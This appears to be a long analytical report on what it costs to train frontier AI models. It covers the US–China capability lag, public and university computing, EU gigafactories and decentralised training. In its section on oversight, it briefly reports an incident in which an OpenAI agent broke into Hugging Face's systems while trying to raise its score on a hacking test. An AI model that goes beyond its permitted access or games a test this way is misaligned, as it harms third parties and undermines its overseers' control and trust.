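DeepSeek (2026) lists a preview of V4 in April 2026 and the finished V4-Pro in August. The newest model on the list is an October update of the smaller V4.1-Flash. TechNode's *DeepSeek V5 identifiers surface in official Harness code repository* (2026) reported that names for three versions of V5 had appeared in the company's public code in late October. DeepSeek's list still had no V5 by mid-November.

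DeepSeek no longer operates like a low-budget lab, which suggests that it does not expect cheap training runs to be enough. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) reports that the company was expanding its staff, computing capacity and fundraising when it released V4-Pro. Investors reportedly value it at $74 billion, and China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) reports that it is preparing to list its shares in Shanghai.

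### What other developers got for their training runs

Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored about 126, and GPT-5 scored 150. The next table lists index scores beside Epoch AI's estimates of training computation. Cost estimates use the usual formula, assuming 35% utilisation and $2 an hour. The last column gives the number of months since an American model had scored at least as high. This is a minimum for the lag, because another model may have reached that score sooner.

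| Model | Release | Training FLOP | Cost of final run | Score | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | $24 million | 144.9 | 5, behind o3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | $7 million | 146.5 | 7, behind o3 |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | $7 million | 144.6 | 8, behind o3 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $9 million | 148.2 | 6, behind GPT-5 |
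| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | $106 million | 150.0 | |

Slightly less than six months after GPT-5, a Moonshot AI model came within two points of its score using about an eleventh of the computation. The scores' margins of error overlap, so the two models may be equally good on these tests. The cost estimates are probably too low for models that relied heavily on reinforcement learning, and Epoch AI calls its FLOP estimates for GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max speculative.

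By April 2026, the newest Chinese models had matched or passed GPT-5. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2, and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9. But that month OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2.

The companies behind these models spend much more than the training runs cost, but still far less than the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined. According to ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*, MiniMax kept its initial spending down by owning no training clusters, a strategy the company calls "light-asset".

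American export controls do not keep Mistral, the French developer, from buying Nvidia's best chips. In early 2026, its annualized revenue was $400 million, at least five times Z.ai's. Yet the open-weight models that British and American evaluators identified as closest to the frontier that year came from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Revenue is only a rough guide to what Mistral spent on research, but access to chips and higher revenue were evidently not enough to put it ahead of those three.

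### A tenth of the revenue

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the combined AI revenue of the six main Chinese developers at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, by 张, covers the findings in Chinese.

| Company | Annualised AI revenue |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
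| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot AI | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of access to models, so they understate what AI earns those companies through advertising and cloud computing. DeepSeek's revenue is also uncertain. The research firm Rhodium Group put it at only $500 million.

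Open weights are one reason the revenue is so low, because they let other companies sell a model without having paid for the research. Z.ai began selling GLM 5.3 Flash on the marketplace OpenRouter on 26 August 2026 and released its weights at the same time. Twelve other companies were selling the model a day later, and 26 were by mid-September, eight of them at lower prices. Z.ai's share of the model's use on OpenRouter fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days.

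Investors have made up much of the shortfall. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI raised about 9 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) in 2025 and 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Their combined 2026 total was less than half of what Anthropic raised in its May round alone.

### The gap in preferences and in months

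Stanford HAI's figure of 2.7% for the American lead in March 2026 comes from Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers and choose the better one. Arena turns these votes into ratings like those of chess players. The best models had ratings of around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points. On the standard chess scale, the chance that a user prefers the higher-rated model is then:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-40/400}} \approx 56\%$$

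Despite the 2.7% gap in ratings, users would still choose the Chinese model 44% of the time. The size of the gap as a percentage means little, because the rating scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the gap to about 1.6% without changing any model.

Lags in months are easier to interpret, and several groups have estimated them. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills, and Clark (2026) describes the results in *Import AI 465*. Epoch AI collects its own estimates in *Open-weight models* and separately compares American and Chinese models.

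| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Chinese and American models, many tests | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight and leading models, many tests | 3 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, many tests | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, many tests | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, narrow hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
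| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly from photos | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the gap differ partly because researchers calculate it in different ways. Developers release models every few weeks or months, and a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an American one. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that a researcher can measure the delay from the American model that scored just above the Chinese one, from the one that scored just below, or from a smooth line fitted to all the American scores. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored between GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so it was eight months behind if measured from GPT-5 and five if measured from Gemini 3 Pro.

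A model can also be much less capable than the leading one despite a short lag. According to yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index of test results in June 2026, matching a version of GPT-5 that was only 3.4 months older. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, which scored 60.

Tests on which models score near 100% make the models look closer in ability than they are. On MATH, a set of competition problems, DeepSeek's R1 scored 97.3% and a 7-billion-parameter model trained on its answers scored 92.8%. On AIME, a harder mathematics exam, R1 scored 79.8% and the smaller model scored 55.5%.

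Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests, which raises its scores more than its general ability. Epoch AI thinks that models trained on a stronger model's outputs may be especially prone to this. It cites OpenAI's "mini" models, which often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge. Chinese and American developers both have good reason to tune their models this way, since test results are cheap advertising.

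Long tasks give small errors more chances to matter. AISI found that the lag was somewhat longer on its cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into over many steps, than on its 70 tests of narrow hacking skills. User-preference rankings mostly reward answers that look good to someone reading them for a minute or two. On one such ranking, Arena's tests of website design, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models when it came out in July 2026, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). That headline overstates the result. CAISI's preliminary comparison of K3 included only one hacking benchmark, with 41 tasks, so its estimate of K3's hacking ability had an unusually wide margin of error.

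The lag on long tasks matters more for judging who can build the most capable model, so six to eight months seems a fairer estimate of the gap than three or four. The preference ranking is probably more useful to a customer who wants a website or a summary.

### Whether the gap is widening

The gap seems to have narrowed in 2025 and then stayed about the same or widened a little. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, says it narrowed dramatically in 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it widened from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026. On Arena, the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in early 2026, according to The Next Web (2026).

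AISI's results instead suggest that the gap has narrowed, since it had measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking skills through most of 2025. Epoch AI's later estimate of six to seven months is based on different tests, so it isn't evidence that the gap has widened again. Most of the broader estimates predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, warned in January 2026 that the gap with the United States "may actually be widening", according to The Standard's *Dazzling Chinese AI debuts mask growing pains*. His view deserves some weight because his company's shares had just begun trading, so he had little commercial reason to say this.

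Epoch AI's plausible explanation for the fairly stable lag is that the leaders' advantage in computing has stayed, by its guess, at roughly tenfold. There is also a limit to how much copying alone can shorten the lag. Even if a follower understood a new model's methods on the day of its release, it might need three months to train its own version, while the leader kept improving.

### Chips as well as money

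The United States began cutting China off from the best AI chips in 2022 (Fortune, 2026). Nvidia then designed weaker versions for the Chinese market, including the H800 that DeepSeek used for V3. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on advanced chips.

The accounts of large Chinese companies support him, at least for 2025. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had 170 billion yuan (about $25 billion) in cash left after capital expenditure that year, according to Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*. Yet Tencent's capital expenditure trended down because the company had trouble getting AI chips. Alibaba did better because it can produce its own chips and has more access to data centres abroad.

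Chip supply improved in 2026 as the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made more chips, Nvidia's H200 became easier to get, and Chinese firms used advanced chips in other countries. Rhodium Group expects AI capital expenditure at the 13 Chinese companies it surveyed to double to $139 billion, compared with about $800 billion of data-centre investment in the United States. As spending rose, the three companies went from having spare cash to being 16 billion yuan short in the first half of the year. Chips were probably the tighter limit in 2025, but by 2026 money had become a serious limit too.

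Export controls also raise the price of computing for Chinese developers, because the chips they can legally buy have often delivered much less performance per dollar. A Chinese developer with the same budget as an American one would therefore still be at a disadvantage. This makes the Chinese lag a poor measure of how much a small budget alone would set back a developer elsewhere, and it probably overstates the effect. However, Chinese developers also pay lower salaries, which offsets some of the extra expense. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year at DeepSeek and around $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic.

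Epoch AI doubts that the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years, because China can't quickly expand its production of advanced chips. After that, the size of the gap depends on export rules, smuggling and how much Chinese chipmakers improve. The Chinese state could help, but Rhodium Group expects it to keep spending mainly on chips rather than on the labs that train models.

### Heavy spenders that did not lead

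Heavy spending on computation did not put xAI in the lead in the summer of 2025. It trained Grok 4 with several times as much computation as OpenAI used for GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored 147.4 on the capabilities index, below GPT-5 and almost the same as o3, which OpenAI had released in April. Kimi K2.5 later matched Grok 4 with about 1% of the computation. The computation estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different, but Epoch AI also thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size.

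Meta has had a similar experience. After DeepSeek matched Llama 3.1 405B so cheaply, Meta reportedly discussed abandoning Behemoth, the largest model in its next series. Its Muse Spark, released in April 2026, did much better, scoring 155.1. That was one or two points behind the leading models from Google and OpenAI at the time, and 3.5 points ahead of Kimi K2.6. Meta's money and chips seem to have let it recover quickly but not take the lead.

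### What a given budget buys

In late 2025 and early 2026, a final run costing $7 million to $10 million could produce a model about as good as the best American ones of six to eight months before. For such a run to be worthwhile, a developer also needed a research programme and a team, which cost Z.ai roughly $600 million a year. Even spending that much may not have been enough to keep a developer going. Caixin Global (2025) reported that several Chinese startups had stopped trying to build general-purpose models by the end of 2025 as costs rose. Z.ai continued despite heavy losses.

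A developer could stay at the frontier on about $10 billion a year, which is what Anthropic spent in 2025, if it used the money well. Meta and xAI had computing on that scale and still fell behind.

Staying half a year behind is also getting more expensive. If the four Chinese labs spend the $27 billion they raised in early 2026 over two years, they will each spend about $3.4 billion a year on average. That is not far below the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on research compute in 2025, when it was one of the leaders.

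## Universities, governments and pooled computing

Universities, governments and volunteer networks have all begun training large AI models or paying for the computing. A few of their training runs are nearly as large as those behind well-known models of 2023 and 2024, but none comes close to the frontier of 2026. Most of these actors don't have enough money. The richest governments do, but they seem to lack a team that knows how to use the chips well.

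### Who makes notable models

Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models that Epoch AI counted for 2025, or 91.6%. Universities produced one on their own and five jointly with companies. Other organisations produced the remaining two. Stanford HAI, which reports these figures, finds that industry's share has grown steadily over the past decade.

Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand. A model can qualify by advancing the state of the art, being historically important or attracting many citations. This is a looser standard than being at the frontier, and most of the 95 can't have been among the best general-purpose models of the year. Companies that release models often also count for more, and OpenAI alone had 19. The 91.6% is good evidence of who does the most prominent work in AI, but only indirect evidence of who can build a frontier model.

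Universities used to play a larger role in developing notable AI models. Between 2014 and 2025, Stanford and Tsinghua University each contributed to 26 of them, almost as many as Nvidia's 29, though far fewer than Google's 191. In 2025, Tsinghua still contributed to four, as many as DeepSeek, but Stanford was not among the 20 organisations that Stanford HAI lists for that year.

Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, got results comparable to Grok 4's on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. It attributes this entirely to careful selection of training data, but better training methods probably helped too. The benchmarks also cover only part of what Grok 4 can do.

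### What a university can train

Stanford is one of the world's richest universities, so its computing is a generous guide to what academic groups can use. According to Stanford's *First Hero Run Concludes; Next Cycle Opens July 2*, the university's Marlowe cluster gave 192 H100 chips to a single project in 2026, to train a model called PSI-32B. At 35% utilisation, three months (about 7.8 million seconds) on those chips would provide:

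$$192 \times 9.89 \times 10^{14} \times 0.35 \times 7.8 \times 10^{6} \approx 5 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

GPT-6 Astra took roughly 1,800 times as much.

Marin, a project that began at Stanford and now belongs to the non-profit Open Athena, began training a model with 535 billion parameters in August 2026, of which 23 billion are active for each token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says the foundation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife Lori donated the computing. Pre-training was due to end on 1 December, with post-training to follow.

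Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts Stanford's Marin training run at about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP on 11 Nvidia systems with 72 chips each. That is about four-fifths of the compute DeepSeek used to pre-train V3, released in December 2024. The run would cost about $4 million by the usual formula. Renting all the chips for the full three months would cost closer to $9 million, assuming each chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

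Marin divides its computing between experiments and final training runs very differently from the leading companies. Before the main run, the team trained a series of small models, from 1.6 billion to 27.7 billion parameters, to predict how the large one would behave. They noticed abnormally large parameter updates and changed the training method to keep the large run from failing. According to Huxiu, these tests used about 1% as much computation as the main run. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) describes several earlier projects with runs of up to 10²³ FLOP, each of which adds a few per cent more. OpenAI, by contrast, used about nine-tenths of its research compute in 2024 for work other than final training runs.

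So a team that publishes its work and learns from other teams' work can avoid much of the cost of experiments, at least while it stays well behind the frontier. Marin also has only ten full-time staff, up from one a year earlier. But it depends on a single large gift, and it would need another to train a bigger model next year.

### American and British public money

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives American researchers access to computing, data and models. It began as a pilot in January 2024, with partners including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft. GovExec (2026) reports that it is becoming a permanent part of the research infrastructure of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the government agency that runs it. Congress has not made it permanent by law, although MeriTalk reports that senators from both parties reintroduced a bill to do so in 2026.

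In September 2026, NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre for NAIRR, according to Bruch (2026). GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* lists the funding as covering operations, management and coordination but not infrastructure purchases, so none of it buys chips. *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) describes a separate NSF programme for an initial ten state and regional computing hubs.

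That $100 million is roughly what Anthropic spent on computing each day in the third quarter of 2026. If NSF spent all of it on a single training run at the usual prices, it would get about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. If NSF divided the money equally among ten hubs, each could rent about 570 H100s for a year. NSF has chosen to help many researchers a little, which fits its description of NAIRR's purpose as expanding access to advanced AI research capabilities and expertise. It would therefore be unfair to judge the programme by whether it produces a frontier model.

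American public spending on AI is small compared with private investment. Stanford HAI counts about $20.4 billion of federal contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024, 7% of what private investors put into American AI companies in 2025 alone.

Britain has spent more public money on AI contracts than any other country in Europe. Stanford HAI puts the total at $1.6 billion from 2013 to 2024. These contracts cover AI of every kind, not just computing, yet the 2024 total of $454 million was less than 5% of what Anthropic spent in 2025. Britain is also part of OpenAI's Stargate programme of data-centre partnerships, which may bring more chips to the country without giving the government a model of its own.

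### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union has a much larger plan. In July 2026, it invited companies, investors and public bodies to bid to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", which are very large data centres for AI. E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* gives a range of 25,000 to 75,000 chips for each of four smaller sites and 40,000 to 100,000 for each of three larger ones. The planning figures count these chips in H100-equivalents and treat them as minimums, with the lower number for the first phase and the higher one for the full site. All seven sites at full size would therefore have at least:

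$$4 \times 75{,}000 + 3 \times 100{,}000 = 600{,}000 \text{ H100-equivalents}$$

That is about a third of what OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025, and slightly less than SpaceXAI had. The first phase would provide only 220,000. Europe will be much further behind by the time the sites open, probably in late 2028. If OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, it will have more than 10 million H100-equivalents.

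Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, reports that only about €1 billion of the €30 billion planned for the EU's gigafactories is committed. eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories* puts the EU's own contribution at up to €500 million for each smaller site and €1 billion for each larger one, or €5 billion in total. Member states are to add to this, and private investors are to supply more than €20 billion. Most of the public money will come from an EU budget that doesn't begin until 2028, according to *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) by EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together.

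Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026, but the deadline moved to 3 December for the larger sites and is now 4 February 2027 for the smaller ones. The dates changed because member states needed more time to finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

If the money arrives, it should buy more than the plan's minimum number of chips. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, 600,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $19 billion. A single larger site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could also train a model with about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, which is more than Anthropic used for most of its 2026 models.

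The gigafactories could thus handle a final training run at or near today's frontier, but their design makes such a run unlikely. EuroHPC JU lists frontier training among their uses, along with adapting and running models for researchers, public authorities and small companies. A developer would need most of a site to itself for months, plus several times as much computing for experiments. Private owners will also want to rent to whoever pays. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that the tender calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model", in which public money mainly guarantees the owners some customers.

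The EU calls the gigafactories "sovereign", although most of the chips will probably be American. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm.

### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates has more money available for AI than almost any other government. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the country has invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. The UAE has produced the Falcon family of open-weight models and has a framework agreement with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus.

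Filled with recent Nvidia servers, the campus could hold about 6 million H100-equivalents, ten times the minimum for all seven European sites.

| Computing | H100-equivalents | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's PSI-32B run | 192 | Finished |
| Marin's large run | About 2,000 | Pre-training due to end 1 December |
| All seven EU gigafactories, first phase | At least 220,000 | Bidding |
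| All seven EU gigafactories, full size | At least 600,000 | Bidding |
| OpenAI at the end of 2025 | 1.74 million | In use |
| UAE campus | About 6 million | Framework agreed |

Much of the campus's capacity may go to an American lab rather than Emirati developers, because the campus includes Stargate UAE, part of OpenAI's programme. The Emirates accepted US export conditions and limits on working with China in exchange for access to American chips.

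Other national programmes show a similar dependence. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an index from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, in which about 70% of sovereign AI projects have at least one foreign partner. Four-fifths of those partners are American.

### Whether a country should build its own frontier model

The best argument for a national model is that a foreign government can cut off access to models built in its country. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July.

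*Sovereign by necessity?* compares this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, though a longtime US ally, then built Galileo because it could not fully rely on American assurances.

Yet the paper concludes that almost no country should try to train frontier models. Doing so would take billions of dollars, a bill that grows each year, and a research workforce that most countries don't have and couldn't hire. The paper recommends cheaper ways to gain some control:

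- Running open-weight or licensed models on computers the country controls, for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.
- Adapting open-weight models to national languages and needs, for less than $10 million each.
- Testing models independently and training people to operate them, for tens of millions of dollars a year.

Relying on open-weight models seems right for most countries. A government that has stored a model's parameters can keep using it whatever a foreign supplier decides. Access to future models is less secure, because their developers may stop releasing parameters. In July 2026, the United States was also reported to be considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, so it could end up influencing access to both closed models and their main substitute.

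The cost argument is less convincing for the richest governments. The Emirates' AI investments since early 2024 have exceeded $50 billion a year, at least five times what Anthropic spent in 2025, although much of that went to investments abroad. If money were the only obstacle, the Emirates could have a frontier developer by now. *Sovereign by necessity?* finds that no state outside the United States and China is credibly on the way to independent frontier capability, and stresses know-how that money alone doesn't buy. Meta and xAI had plenty of chips and still fell behind, which also suggests that know-how matters.

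### Pooling money between countries

*Sovereign by necessity?* also recommends that countries pool capability within their regions. The economic case is that they would share one fixed cost. Ten governments that each spent $1 billion a year on their own models would probably get ten models well behind the frontier, but together they could match Anthropic's 2025 budget.

The gigafactories show how hard this is. Eighteen member states have signed the agreement to buy computing jointly, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website. But the plan spreads the sites across at least seven countries and rents them to many users, so the EU is pooling money without concentrating the chips. A joint frontier project would have to give one team most of the computing, and most of the governments paying for it would have to accept that the team worked in another country. It would also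 have to make decisions much faster, since agreeing seven national budgets can take longer than a leading developer takes to release its next model.

### Training one model at many sites

Decentralised training combines chips in many places over the internet, which might avoid the need for a large data centre. The main difficulty is communication, because in ordinary training each group of chips calculates how the parameters should change after every batch of text, and all the groups exchange their results before continuing. Epoch AI calculates in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way over typical home connections would take about 5,000 years.

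Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe the largest completed run to date, which reduced the communication enormously. It worked as follows.

1. Each participant started with the same copy of the model and a share of the training text.
2. It trained alone for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes.
3. It calculated how much each parameter had changed.
4. It compressed these changes and uploaded them, keeping a record of what it had left out so that it could add most of it to the next update.
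5. A program called a validator checked samples of the updates, partly by testing whether they improved the model's predictions, and chose up to 20 updates.
6. Every participant downloaded the chosen updates, averaged them and applied the average to its own copy. Then the cycle began again.

If θ stands for the model's parameters, *R* for the number of chosen updates and Δ̂ for one participant's compressed update (the old parameters minus the new ones), the last step is:

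$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \frac{\alpha}{R} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \hat{\Delta}_r$$

The number α controls how far the shared model moves each time, and was 1 for most of the run.

The compression kept only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096. Each one took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, compared with 32 bits for every value in an uncompressed update:

$$\frac{4096 \times 32}{64 \times (2 + 12)} \approx 146$$

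An update was therefore 146 times smaller. Each exchange took about 70 seconds, so the chips spent about 94.5% of their time training.

Anyone with suitable hardware could join and earn rewards on a blockchain called Bittensor. The validator discouraged cheating by giving each participant different text. If an update improved predictions more on other text than on the participant's own share, the participant had probably copied it from someone else, and so received a negative score. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, about 17 at a time.

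Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which used nearly twice as much computation. It did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests, such as HellaSwag. The comparison favors Covenant-72B, because Llama 2 came out in 2023 and training data has improved since then. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, says people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024.

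### How far decentralised training is from the frontier

Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The last column shows how many times larger GPT-6 Astra's run was than each of the others.

| Run | FLOP | GPT-6 Astra's multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | 2,000 |
| Marin (planned) | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 350 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 280 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 1 |

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs were about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs but were growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both rates held, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. So far, the gap has instead roughly doubled, because frontier runs have grown while Covenant-72B falls within the range of sizes Epoch AI had already described.

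Bandwidth is probably no longer the main limit on pooled training. Epoch AI thinks developers could combine existing methods to train much larger models, but doubts that they can gather enough chips. The largest network it found had about a 300th of the training speed of a frontier data centre. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached a speed that could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4. Bitcoin mining equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But the owners of that equipment expect to earn their money back, and an AI network would need a similar way to pay its contributors.

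Adding more sites also makes training less efficient, because each site trains for a while without the others' updates. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the computation by a factor of 1.5. Extending that trend to 10,000 sites suggests that a decentralised run would need about six times the computation of an ordinary run to produce an equally good model.

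The method behind Covenant-72B also requires every participant to hold the entire model. Each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, far more than a home computer has. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz puts the price of eight B200s at about $50 an hour. At that price, the run would have cost about $1.6 million for 17 participants over roughly 80 days of training.

Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, avoids the memory problem by giving each participant only part of the model. Its system trained a 100-billion-parameter model on single chips that cost $1.25 an hour each, at about 65% of the speed of chips in one data centre. The company stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money, so the test shows that the system works but not that it can produce a good model. Pluralis has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer-grade chips.

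Reinforcement learning suits scattered chips better, because they can generate attempts at a task separately and without the very latest version of the model. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to train INTELLECT-2 this way, starting from an existing 32-billion-parameter model so that it didn't have to do the pre-training itself. It went back to centralised training for the model's larger successor, INTELLECT-3.

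The largest developers can use the same methods to connect their own data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* considers a company that divides ten gigawatts of computing among several sites because no single location can supply enough electricity. The company could train a model with about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, more than 50 times the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. Better methods for training across many sites may therefore help the largest developers as much as the volunteers.

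## What a small number of developers means for oversight

If only a few companies can build frontier models, everyone else depends on those companies to build them safely. Cottier and colleagues argue that a small group of developers could coordinate more easily on responsible development, but that the public may have little oversight of a very powerful technology. They also expect universities and the wider society to have less influence on it. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States now use the high cost of training to decide which developers to regulate, but this criterion already misses some models near the frontier.

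### Agreements among a few developers

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the main obstacle to an agreement to slow down. All the developers might prefer a slower race, but each gains by continuing while the others slow down and loses ground by slowing down alone.

A textbook model of price-fixing shows why the number of developers matters. Suppose *n* identical firms share a benefit equally for as long as they all keep an agreement. A firm that breaks it takes the whole benefit for one period, after which the agreement collapses and nobody gets anything. If δ is how much a firm values a benefit in the next period relative to the same benefit now, keeping the agreement pays when:

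$$\frac{1}{n} \times \frac{1}{1-\delta} \geq 1 \quad \text{or} \quad \delta \geq 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

Four firms can sustain an agreement if their discount factor (δ), the weight they give future payoffs relative to present ones, is at least 0.75, while 20 firms need at least 0.95. A small group can therefore keep an agreement even if its members are fairly impatient. But this result depends on everyone noticing a breach quickly and then being able to take away the cheater's advantage. A developer might train a model in secret, and if AI speeds up AI research, even a short lead could become permanent.

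Competition law restricts agreements between rivals partly because small groups can use them to fix prices. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down and asked the US government to mediate safety talks between competitors or give them a narrow antitrust waiver (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). He feared that within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet.

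This had some support at other companies. In July, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a hacking test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its training, and later said that developers might have to pace themselves. That same month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

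None of this is an agreement. The employees signed as individuals, and Anthropic had promised to spend about $900 billion on computing and infrastructure by November, though some of that capacity will serve customers. An agreement among the leading American developers would also gain them only limited time. Most estimates put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind, so a full pause would use up the lead in roughly that time, or somewhat longer if the Chinese developers had less to copy.

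### Power in a few hands

Amodei also treats concentration as a problem. In a June 2026 essay, he names the balance of power as one of five policy areas that AI will force governments to rethink.

The economic risk is that the first company to reach a valuable capability may face no competition for a while. The political risk is harder to measure. A government or company that wants to do something widely unpopular needs many people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. If AI systems could do the work, whoever controlled them would need far fewer people's consent. With three or four frontier developers, a handful of executives could decide what the systems refuse to do. This prediction concerns systems more capable than today's and assumes that courts, governments and competitors would respond too slowly.

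Concentration also makes AI easier for a government to control. In June 2026, a single order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its Mythos and Fable models for customers everywhere. Such an order could be useful if a model proved dangerous, but it also gives one government power over everyone who relies on the model.

Safety rules could protect the leading companies from competition. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants the government to require rigorous tests of frontier models and to block or reverse the release of any that fail, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, calls this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. It compares Amodei's proposal to drug inventors designing an approval process so expensive that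 generic drug makers never enter the market.

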